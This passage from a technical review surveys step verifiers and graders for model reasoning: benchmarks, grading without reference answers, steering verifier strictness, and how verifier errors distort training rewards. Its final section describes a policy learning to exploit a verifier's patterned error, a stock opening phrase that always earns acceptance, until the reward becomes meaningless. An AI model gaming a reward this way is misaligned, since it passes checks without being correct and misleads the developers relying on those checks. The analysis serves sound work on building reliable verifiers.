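The gains that Robert and Qader report often come from richer information. On programming problems, a teacher that received feedback from running the code brought accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. In mathematics, a critique that kept the correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones did 5.3 points better than a reference solution, but another model had to write the critique. Self-distillation with a worked solution originally matched or beat GRPO while generating one solution of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, instead of eight of up to 16,000. The saving in computation is smaller than those figures suggest, because in a comparison with equal generation budgets, each of its training steps took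 20.6 seconds instead of 11.2.

### When there is no answer to compare with

IG-Search and RLSD need the known answer to compute step scores. A policy trained with either method doesn't need the answer to solve a new question, but neither method produces a verifier that can score steps when the answer is unknown.

The policy's uncertainty about the answer is not a reliable substitute for the known answer, though some methods use uncertainty to guide or stop a model's reasoning. A step that takes the policy from undecided between several answers to nearly sure of one may not be progress. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example.

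A question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy then writes one of two steps, each half the time. The probability of the right answer rises to 0.9 after one step and falls to 0.1 after the other.

Uncertainty, measured as entropy, starts at log 2 = 0.69 nats. After either step it is

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33.

It therefore falls by 0.37 every time. The average gain in the log-probability of the right answer is

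½ log(0.9/0.5) + ½ log(0.1/0.5) = ½ (0.59 − 1.61) = −0.51.

The policy becomes more certain in both cases, but the average gain is negative because a fall to 0.1 lowers the logarithm more than a rise to 0.9 raises it. The average probability of the right answer stays at 0.5. A reward for falling uncertainty would give both steps the same 0.37 and reinforce the misleading one as strongly as the helpful one. The bad subtraction in the pencil problem could be reinforced this way if it left the policy nearly certain that the answer is 26.

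The stepwise informativeness assumption requires that steps that lower the policy's uncertainty also raise the log-probability of the right answer, on average. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues examined how closely real models meet this assumption by tracking sixteen of them through their solutions. They correlated the uncertainty at each point with the negative log-probability of the right answer. A positive correlation means that the policy tends to give the right answer a higher probability as it becomes more certain.

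| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after instruction training | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before instruction training | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after instruction training | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Training on instructions and worked solutions usually strengthened the correlation, but it was weaker on harder problems. The reversal for the distilled DeepSeek model may be partly due to the experiment's 600-token limit on solutions, which is short for a model that reasons at length. Several smaller models also had correlations near or below zero on MATH. A developer can measure this correlation on questions with known answers, but a strong correlation on easy questions is weak evidence of one on hard questions without known answers.

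## Testing verifiers that see only the question and the solution

A developer can test how well a verifier works without answers by choosing questions whose answers are known, hiding those answers from the verifier, and using them only to score its verdicts. Running the same verifier again with the answers visible shows how much worse it does without them. Most published comparisons of this kind cover verdicts on whole solutions or exam marks, and fewer measure how well a verifier finds the wrong step.

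### Right-or-wrong verdicts

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each has one correct solution, one incorrect solution and a reference that gives only the final answer. At least two people checked the labels. A judge decides whether a single solution is correct, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the accuracy of six of the twelve judges that the team tested both with and without the reference.

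| Judge | With the answer | Without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80 | 78.90 | 16.90 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.80 | 80.15 | 13.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00 | 74.40 | 17.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.25 | 75.00 | 8.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10 | 62.10 | 19.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95 | 55.35 | 5.60 |

Eleven of the twelve judges lost between 5.6 and 19.0 points. The twelfth, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scored about 44% either way. The loss in points can understate the effect on weak judges. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 5.6 points, but that was half of its lead over guessing. Qwen3-32B lost 37% of its lead, and its share of wrong verdicts rose from 4.2% to 21.1%.

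When a judge can see the known answer, it mostly has to compare that answer with the solution's. This is not always trivial, and many of the remaining mistakes happen in the comparison. Judges often rejected correct answers that listed values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. A rule-based program that compares answers correctly judged 85.6% of the solutions with numerical answers but only 51.6% of those with answers in words.

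Without the reference, the judge has to solve the problem or check the working to tell whether the solution's answer is right. Qwen3-235B-A22B has almost sixty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but scored less than six points higher. Dedicated reward models don't do much better. When Yan and colleagues had six of them choose between the correct and incorrect solution to each question, the best chose correctly 78% of the time.

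VerifyBench counts a solution as correct if its answer matches the reference, even if a step is wrong. The 17-point loss therefore doesn't measure how many wrong steps a verifier would miss.

Seeing the reasoning doesn't always help a judge that has no reference answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave ten judges either a final answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and never a reference answer. One test used Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of factual questions. Only 23.2% of those answers were correct. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

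| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | With reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made the weak judge more likely to accept answers, while the two strong judges rejected more answers, including many more right ones. In a controlled experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. This suggests that the judges respond to fluency as well as content.

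The same experiment on GSM8K shows how a test can make a lenient judge look better than it is. About 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's verdicts were correct 94.6% of the time when it was shown the reasoning, up from 75.2% without it. But a judge that accepted everything would have scored 94.0%, and Qwen3-8B accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers.

### Marks for proofs

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. Six models then marked the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table gives their mean absolute error in points.

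| Grader | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

Without the marking scheme and the reference solution, o3's error rises by 0.7 points and DeepSeek-R1's more than doubles. Most of the benefit comes from the marking scheme. Every grader except o3 does better with the scheme alone than with both, and the reference solution alone barely helps DeepSeek-R1.

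Part of this advantage arises because the experts marked with the same schemes, though they could also give credit for other approaches. A language model had written each scheme from the reference solutions. A grader that sees the scheme can therefore divide the seven points as these experts did. Mathematical skill alone isn't enough to determine whether a solution with a missing case should lose one point or three. When o3 used a newly generated scheme instead, its marks agreed less well with the experts'.

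Without either document, all six graders were too generous on average, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. Ma and colleagues found that o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Proofs that deserved 5 to 7 got 0.8 points less than when o3 had both documents. Its marks for weak and strong proofs were therefore too close together, which makes it harder to use them to choose between proofs. In a best-of-16 test with new proofs, o3 chose significantly worse ones without the documents than with a marking scheme.

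One would expect a grader that can solve the problem to be less affected. The results for o3 fit this, since it wrote the best proofs in five of the six competitions and also had the smallest error without the documents. But a model that is better at proofs may be better at marking for other reasons. A more direct test would compare one grader's errors on problems it can solve with its errors on those it can't. Srivatsa and colleagues found that a model's ability to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would locate a student's first error, but they tested models both with and without references.

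Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made their test harder by taking official solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserting subtle errors. They measured agreement with the expert marks by a weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − (Σ w · observed) / (Σ w · expected),

where the sums run over all pairs of marks and the weight w grows with the square of the difference between the two marks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70 even with both documents, and the best reached only 0.53 without them.

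The documents had a small average effect of 0.06. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the experts when the documents were left out. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and invented content. The test has only 48 solutions, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

Graders without references can also be too harsh. On machine-generated flawed proofs, Qwen3.5-27B, running without extended reasoning, marked 1.5 points too high with both documents and 3.4 points too low without them. Fine-tuning on such proofs reduced the error without the documents to 0.2 points, but kappa in that setting rose only from −0.11 to 0.06. The fine-tuned model gave about the right marks on average but still couldn't tell better proofs from worse ones.

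### Marks for exams

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM graders on a university computer-vision exam that 570 students took. Two people had marked each submission out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The team compared each model's total with the average of the two human totals.

Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had a mean absolute error of 3.34 points with the full prompt and marked 1.78 points too low on average. When the team removed the reference solution, the error rose to about 4.1 points and the model marked 3.30 points too high on average. The average mark rose by about five points but the mean absolute error by only 0.8, so a university that looked only at the absolute error would have missed most of the change.

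The model still had the rubric, the grading guidelines and a list of scorable items, so this did not test grading without any guidance. Removing the guidelines or the list changed the error by at most 0.12 points. The rubric stayed in the prompt throughout and probably supplied much of the same information, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the proof results, where the marking scheme mattered most.

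A reference solution can also make marking less accurate. With the full prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked too low, with an error of 7.49 points. Removing the solution cut that error by 3.12 points. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the model had relied too heavily on the reference, perhaps penalising students who had solved the task in another way. On a second exam, from a machine-learning course, removing the solution made almost no difference for this model.

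### Faulty steps behind right answers

Solutions with right answers but wrong steps are a good test of a step verifier, because the final answer doesn't reveal the error. ProcessBench contains 521 of them. Zhang and colleagues report how often several verifiers found the error, averaged with equal weight for each of the benchmark's four parts. The GSM8K part has only seven such solutions, so the last column instead gives every solution equal weight.

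| Verifier | Average of the four parts | All 521 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Trained on PRM800K's human labels, 7B | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Four correct verdicts on GSM8K account for much of Skywork-PRM-7B's published average. Counting all solutions equally widens the gap between the two Qwen verifiers from 4 points to 10.

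It is more useful to compare the share of errors a verifier finds in solutions with right answers and in solutions with wrong answers. On the MATH part, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates the same share in both groups, so its judgment doesn't seem to depend on whether the answer looks right. Skywork-PRM-7B finds 27% of the errors in solutions with right answers and about half of those in solutions with wrong answers, which suggests that it partly judges the answer instead of the working. A developer can run this comparison on any verifier that will have to work without known answers, and a large gap is a sign that the verifier may have the same problem.

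### Hard2Verify

ProcessBench's solutions come from 2024 models, and most of its problems have a single final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, built from 80 recent problems from ten olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. About 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours judging the steps and could consult official solutions. The verifiers see only the question and the solution being checked.

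Under the strict marking scheme, a step fails if it contains a mistake, builds on an earlier mistake or relies on a claim without enough support. By this standard, 58% of the steps are correct. Errors usually come a few steps into a solution. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the verifier labels every step. In the second, it gets credit for deciding whether the solution as a whole is free of errors, which follows from its step labels. The third is ProcessBench's task of finding the first wrong step. All three use the same kind of F1 as ProcessBench. The team tested 29 verifiers, including these:

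| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B (AURORA) | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Without a reference, GPT-5 could usually tell whether a long proof contained an error, but it was much less reliable at identifying the first one. Part of the gap comes from the prompt. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 label every step and took the first one it marked wrong, instead of asking directly for the first error, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but lowered a weaker open model's by nearly twelve, so both prompts are worth trying.

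The trained verifiers did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task here. Pandit and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing because they set the guessing baseline at 50. But a verifier that accepted half of all solutions at random, and picked a random step in the rest, would name the right step in about 5% of flawed solutions and score around 10. A score of 37.3 is far above that, but still too low for the verifier to be relied on.

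On Hard2Verify, AURORA's verifier was much better than the larger Qwen verifier at labelling every step but worse at finding the first error. Hard2Verify marks every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, so a verifier can gain a lot on step labelling by continuing to reject steps after a solution has gone wrong, even if it starts rejecting them too late. AURORA's verifier had also led on UniversalBench, which counts steps after the first error too.

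The weak verifiers accepted nearly every step, whether correct or flawed. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point, and an open 36-billion-parameter verifier approved the step without mentioning the gap. The verifiers that caught the most errors tended to be the best at solving hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that some solving ability may be necessary for verification, though a correlation across models can't establish this.

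Longer reasoning helped more than repeated checks. gpt-oss-20B's score on the first task rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest, while a majority vote over as many as 16 checks at the lowest setting made little difference. Voting had made Rahman and colleagues' judge much more accurate at labeling steps. It may have helped less on Hard2Verify because most of the checks make the same mistake of accepting an unsupported claim.

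Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models that wrote the solutions check its own work. A model usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the researchers read as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But exceeding that share takes little skill, because a model that approved all of its own steps would already match it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst at catching its own errors.

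GPT-5's scores date from October 2025, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. o1-mini had already scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in January 2025. In 2026, Fan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter verifier scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, and FARE-20B, a 20-billion-parameter verifier, scored 51.1 on finding the first error in Hard2Verify. Both are small open models, and larger ones may well do better.

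### Accepting flawed steps and rejecting sound ones

A verifier can accept a flawed solution or reject a sound one, and how much each mistake matters depends on how many of the solutions are sound. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of sound solutions and 40% of flawed ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are sound, it accepts 72 sound ones and 8 flawed ones, so 90% of what it accepts is sound. If only 20 are sound, it accepts 18 sound ones and 32 flawed ones, so only 36% of what it accepts is sound. The same verifier may therefore be much less useful on hard problems, where fewer solutions are sound, than on easy ones.

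Telling a lenient verifier to be strict can make its scores less accurate. On the computer-vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues tried a preamble telling the model to award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit to a task that doesn't run correctly. The preamble raised the mean error to 8 points or more for 14 of 17 open models. The sentence about partial credit alone made two of the three models tested give almost every student zero. Changing only the description of the grader, for instance from "harsh" to "fair", made little difference.

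On the machine-learning exam, the same preamble reduced the errors of seven of the 17 models. Those models had been marking too generously, and the preamble partly offset this by making them stricter. An instruction that helps correct the average mark on one exam can therefore make marking much less accurate on another.

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues instead adjusted strictness inside the model. Their verifiers check a solution in writing, usually with one paragraph per step. The team hypothesized that a verifier already leans toward accepting or rejecting a step before it starts writing about it. They looked for this tendency in the model's hidden state (the list of numbers it computes internally at a given point in the text) at the paragraph break.

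To find it, they had a verifier check 500 flawed solutions 16 times each. They kept the solutions for which at least one check found the error and at least one other accepted everything. They then recorded the hidden state just before the paragraph about the wrong step and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average before correct rejections) − (average before wrong acceptances).

Because both averages come from the same solutions, the difference should mostly reflect the verdict and not the subject matter. To make the verifier stricter, they add a multiple α of d to the hidden state h at each paragraph break and rescale the result to its original length:

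h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

They built a second vector for leniency in the same way, using sound solutions that the verifier sometimes rejected.

With Qwen3-8B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the first vector reduced wrong acceptances by up to 33.3%, and the second reduced wrong rejections by up to 56.5%. The effect was concentrated around the 22nd of the model's 36 layers. The vectors changed the verifier's written checks as well as its verdicts. One solution wrongly simplified x − 16 + 100 − 25 to x + 44, and the ordinary verifier accepted it. With the strictness vector, the verifier redid the arithmetic and correctly got x + 59.

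Applying one vector everywhere mainly exchanges one kind of error for the other. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a small additional network to estimate from the hidden states whether a solution is sound. It adds the strictness vector if the solution is probably flawed and the leniency vector if it is probably sound, and otherwise leaves the verifier alone. It also skips paragraph breaks where the hidden state already points in the chosen direction. These are the results for finding the first error in Hard2Verify:

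| Method | First errors located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, vote over 8 checks | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B, vote over 8 checks | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 |
| FARE-20B, VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

Voting made both verifiers accept more sound solutions but hardly helped them find errors. VerifySteer found more errors while using about a seventh of the compute of eight checks. On ProcessBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's average from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same average as a vote over four checks.

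The method needs access to a model's internal state, so developers can't apply it to a commercial model they use only through its public interface. It also needs labelled solutions to build the vectors and train the small network, and these experiments used about 11,000. That network also verifies solutions without a reference, so if it misjudges solutions to a new kind of problem, it will push the main verifier in the wrong direction. Even at its best, FARE-20B failed to locate the first error in 63% of the flawed solutions.

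### How the loss depends on the task

| Task | Verifier | With a reference | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong verdict, accuracy | Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Proof marks out of 7, mean error | o3 | 0.96 | 1.68 |
| Exam marks out of 35, mean error | Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | about 4.1 |
| Detecting an error in a physics solution, balanced accuracy | Eight judges, average | 79.6% | 63.7% |
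| Locating that error exactly | The same judges | 37.9% | 26.1% |
| ProcessBench F1 | AURORA's verifier | 74.3 | 73.7 |

For the first row and the physics solutions, the reference is only the final answer. For the exam it is a worked solution, and for the proofs it is a worked solution with a marking scheme. Because the references and the measures differ, the rows can be compared only roughly.

The loss is large for right-or-wrong verdicts because the known answer is almost enough to decide them. For proof marks, the loss is large mainly because the grader no longer has the marking scheme, which shows how to divide the points.

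The bare answer helps less with locating an error, because it doesn't show which line is wrong. A worked solution helped most of the judges that Srivatsa and colleagues tested, so taking one away from a verifier that had relied on it could hurt performance more than taking away the bare answer.

AURORA's result is weak evidence that the loss is generally negligible, since the physics judges lost nearly twelve points. A small loss can also mean that the verifier was poor to begin with. Rerunning Hard2Verify's verifiers with access to the official solutions would give a much better estimate of the loss for strong models and long proofs.

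### Choosing a test

A developer who only wants to select answers should run best-of-N on problems with hidden answers and compare the verifier with majority voting. One who wants to assign marks needs the average signed error, calculated separately for weak and strong work, and the usual disagreement between two human markers. The sign matters because an average error of three points can mean that nearly everyone gets three points too many.

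A verifier that has to find faulty steps needs a test with step labels. ProcessBench suits problems with final answers, up to olympiad level, and Hard2Verify suits proofs by strong models. Because results depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions, the developer should also take the policy that the verifier will check and have experts label a sample of its solutions. In the test, the verifier must run exactly as it will in use, with the same prompt and no reference.

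The sample should include enough flawed solutions with right answers to score them separately. If the true detection rate is near 50%, about 100 such solutions give a 95% margin of error of roughly ten points. With seven, as in ProcessBench's GSM8K part, the margin is about 37 points. The developer should report the share of errors located and the share of sound solutions accepted as separate figures, next to the scores of a verifier that accepts everything. A higher F1 on another benchmark is no reason to trust a verifier if it accepts almost all the sound solutions in this sample but few of its rejections fall on the right step.

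## Using verifiers on problems whose answer nobody has

Open research questions and new exercises that nobody has solved have no answer key. Most step verifiers still run on them, but the only way to check their verdicts is to read the policy's solutions.

### Training a verifier without labels or answers

In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM, uPRM, on solutions with no step labels and no known answers. The training signal comes from a language model's own opinion of each step. The model reads the question and the steps in order, with a plus or minus sign after each step, and the team records how probable the model finds each sign. If p_t is the probability of a plus after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

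S(j) = log p_1 + … + log p_(j−1) + log(1 − p_j).

For "no error", the score is the sum of log p_t over the steps. Suppose the model assigns the "plus" label probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80 on the four steps of the pencil solution. The score for an error at step 3 is log(0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70) = log 0.60, while the score for "no error" is log 0.21, so an error at step 3 is the better guess.

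The model judges more reliably when it is given several solutions together. The team therefore joins about 13 solutions into one text, each with signs marking a proposed error position, and averages the scores. The marked solutions at the start of the text serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM, a lightly adapted copy of the same model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct), proposes the error positions, and reinforcement learning makes proposals with high joint scores more likely. After training, the PRM scores each solution separately.

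When every solution in the text has the same label, such as "no error", the model tends to continue the pattern, so the joint score becomes very high whatever the solutions contain. To counter this, the team subtracts a penalty when more than about three quarters of the proposals are "no error" or "error in the first step". The team also rewards the PRM for keeping its predictions spread out, because without enough of this reward the PRM became nearly certain of every prediction by training step 400.

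On ProcessBench, uPRM averages an F1 of 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the same model scores each solution alone. That baseline is weak because the model has to choose a sign without reasoning first. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), in the comparison table for its own verifiers, reports 52.2 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model uPRM came from, when prompted as a critic. uPRM therefore doesn't find errors better than that model, though it takes less compute to run than a written critique. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, uPRM locates 34% of the first errors and accepts only 48% of the sound solutions.

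Best-of-8 selection hardly separated good verifiers from bad ones, since all ten in the test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, with a ceiling of 69.1%. uPRM reached 60.1%, and a verifier that the team trained from the same model on PRM800K's human labels reached 60.0%. The results with weak policies are more informative. With 256 solutions per problem from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a tree search guided by uPRM beat majority voting by 6.9 points. With larger policies, majority voting was hard to beat.

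The method can only bring out judgments the scoring model has already learned. If the model classifies a false lemma as true, it will put a plus after the lemma in every solution, and joint scoring may make the mistake more consistent.

### Having a model derive the reference

If nobody has the answer, another model can try to work it out before the judge sees the solution. In October 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Judges Follow the Reference* on tool calls, where an agent fills in the arguments of a function. The judge checks one value at a time and sees only the last few steps of the agent's work, with each tool's output cut to 1,000 characters, as developers often do to save space.

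In one case, an agent passes a vehicle ID to a car-rental service. The ID is correct, but it first appears at character 2,946 of a search result, so the judge can't see where it came from. All four judges in the main experiments rejected it.

The method, DeRef, adds a model called the deriver, which reads the full history and the description of the function, but not the value the agent proposed. For each argument, the deriver writes a predicted value and its source, or writes that the history doesn't determine the value. The judge reads this text along with its usual input. With the deriver's text, all four judges accepted the vehicle ID.

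The table gives the AUC, in percent, for telling correct values from wrong ones on ComplexFuncBench, a set of tasks with several tool calls each.

| What the judge gets | Qwen3-8B as judge | Qwen3.8-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cut history | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| Full history | 66.9 | 85.5 |
| Cut history and a reference that the judge wrote from it | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Cut history and a revised copy of the proposed call | 81.8 | 93.5 |
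| Cut history and the derived reference | 83.1 | 95.1 |

Across four judges and three benchmarks, the derived reference raised the AUC by between 1.4 and 22.1 points, and every gain was statistically significant. The larger judge did better with the full history than with the cut one, but adding a reference helped it much more than restoring the history. The reference also helped more than longer reasoning. With the full history, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 90.3 when it reasoned at length without a reference, and 96.0 when it had the reference and answered immediately.

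Hiding the agent's proposed value from the deriver prevents it from simply adopting that value. When Ma and colleagues showed the deriver a wrong value, it gave that value as the expected one up to six times as often as when the value was hidden.

They also tested wrong references by replacing the correct value in each reference with a wrong one and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, the judges accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. The AUC fell from 92–100 to 43–78. On the third benchmark, where the team had generated the wrong values by rule, the judges resisted the wrong values better, but three of the four still rejected many more correct ones.

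By contrast, GPT-4o and several other judges that Lee and colleagues tested on factual questions often overruled a wrong reference. This is probably because a judge can recall who Mowgli's enemy is, but not a rental company's vehicle ID. Judging an unsolved mathematics problem is probably closer to the vehicle ID case, and the physics judges that were told a wrong answer was correct did pass many more flawed solutions.

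This limits what the method can do for mathematics. In a tool call, the right value often stands somewhere in the history and the deriver has to find it. For an unsolved problem, the deriver has to solve the problem. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 95% of the time with a correct reference, 50% of the time with a wrong one and 80% of the time with none. If the reference is correct with probability r, it helps only when

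0.95r + 0.50(1 − r) > 0.80,

which requires r to be above two thirds. On problems that the deriver solves a third of the time, these judges would do better without it. The danger is greater if the deriver and the policy make the same mistakes, because the wrong reference will then match the wrong solution. A developer could run the deriver several times and use its answer only when the runs agree, though the runs may share a mistake.

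### Scores that come with a reliability

When an ordinary PRM gives a step 0.7, the user can't tell whether that is a firm estimate or a guess. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (May 2026), Li and colleagues train a verifier, BetaPRM, to output both a score and a measure of how reliable that score is. Its training labels are Monte Carlo counts, so it needs known answers for training but not for use.

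The training data contain the results of N = 16 completions per prefix. If the prefix's true value is 0.5, the number of successes has a standard deviation of 2, so 6 or 10 would be unremarkable. An ordinary PRM trains on the success rate as if it were exact. BetaPRM instead predicts a Beta distribution over the value, with mean μ and concentration κ, and training raises the probability of the observed count K:

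P(K) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β), with α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ,

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N, and B is the Beta function. A high κ means a narrow distribution, which earns a small penalty if the count fits it and a large one if it doesn't. The team adds a further penalty, |μ − K/N| · κ, which lowers the concentration where the score was off and has no effect on the score itself.

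The standard deviation of the prediction is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

A score of 0.7 therefore has an uncertainty of 0.20 if κ is 4 and 0.07 if κ is 40.

In best-of-16 selection on problems with images, the team ranked each solution by its average score, minus a penalty for the share of its steps with a large σ. This beat an ordinary PRM trained on the same data by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the starting model. The two kinds of verifier were about equal at finding wrong steps, so the reliability estimate helped in choosing between solutions but not in judging individual steps.

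Reliability estimates can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. The policy writes a few solutions, and the verifier computes a range for each one's score. Sampling stops if the leading solution's entire range lies above all the others. Otherwise, the method takes the strongest competing solution, cuts it before its first clearly weak step (or its most uncertain step if none is clearly weak), and has the policy continue from there. Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Some of these accuracy gains amount to very few questions. The OlympiadBench scores are consistent with a set of 150 questions, so the 1.3-point gain there would be two questions.

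An ordinary PRM running the same procedure on its scores alone usually used fewer tokens but chose worse solutions. On MathVision with one starting model, for example, it scored 21.4%, compared with 26.0% when the procedure used the learned reliability. The learned reliability therefore contains information that the score doesn't.

However, κ measures how predictable a completer's success is, not whether the step is correct. The same network produces both κ and the score, so it may misjudge both on a new kind of problem, and a confident wrong score would stop the sampling early. Without known answers, the safest way to use κ is probably to have a person read the low-reliability steps and check a few of the high-reliability ones.

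### How verifier errors weaken a training reward

Training on a verifier's verdicts is riskier than ranking solutions with them, because the policy changes in response. Let a be the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts and b the share of right ones that it rejects. If accepted solutions earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, a right solution earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. Group-based training subtracts the average reward, so only the difference matters:

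(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, right solutions get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, a difference of 0.7 instead of 1. In a group of 16 solutions with 4 right ones, the average reward is about 0.375. After subtracting it, a right solution gets +0.525 on average and a wrong one −0.175, which is 70% of the +0.75 and −0.25 that a perfect verifier would give. R1-Zero's training also divides by the standard deviation. The verifier's errors increase that from 0.43 to 0.48, so a right solution ends up with about +1.08 instead of +1.73.

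The reward carries no information when a + b = 1, and it trains the policy to prefer wrong solutions when a + b is greater than 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses this formula to organise a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the solution is right, so all wrong solutions are equally likely to be accepted, however they are worded.

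Under that assumption, policies can tolerate a lot of noise. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate. Two verifiers with the same factor can also lead to different scores. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, a policy scored 20.8 without verifier errors. With a factor of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

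Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a verifier accepts every solution that opens with a particular phrase, and 1% of the policy's solutions do. At the start, a is about 0.01 and the factor is almost 1. But on a hard question that the policy solves 20% of the time, an ordinary solution gets an average reward of 0.2 and one with the phrase always gets 1, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every solution opens with it, a is 1 and the factor is 0. Random errors at the same initial rate couldn't do this, because no wording would get a higher reward than another.

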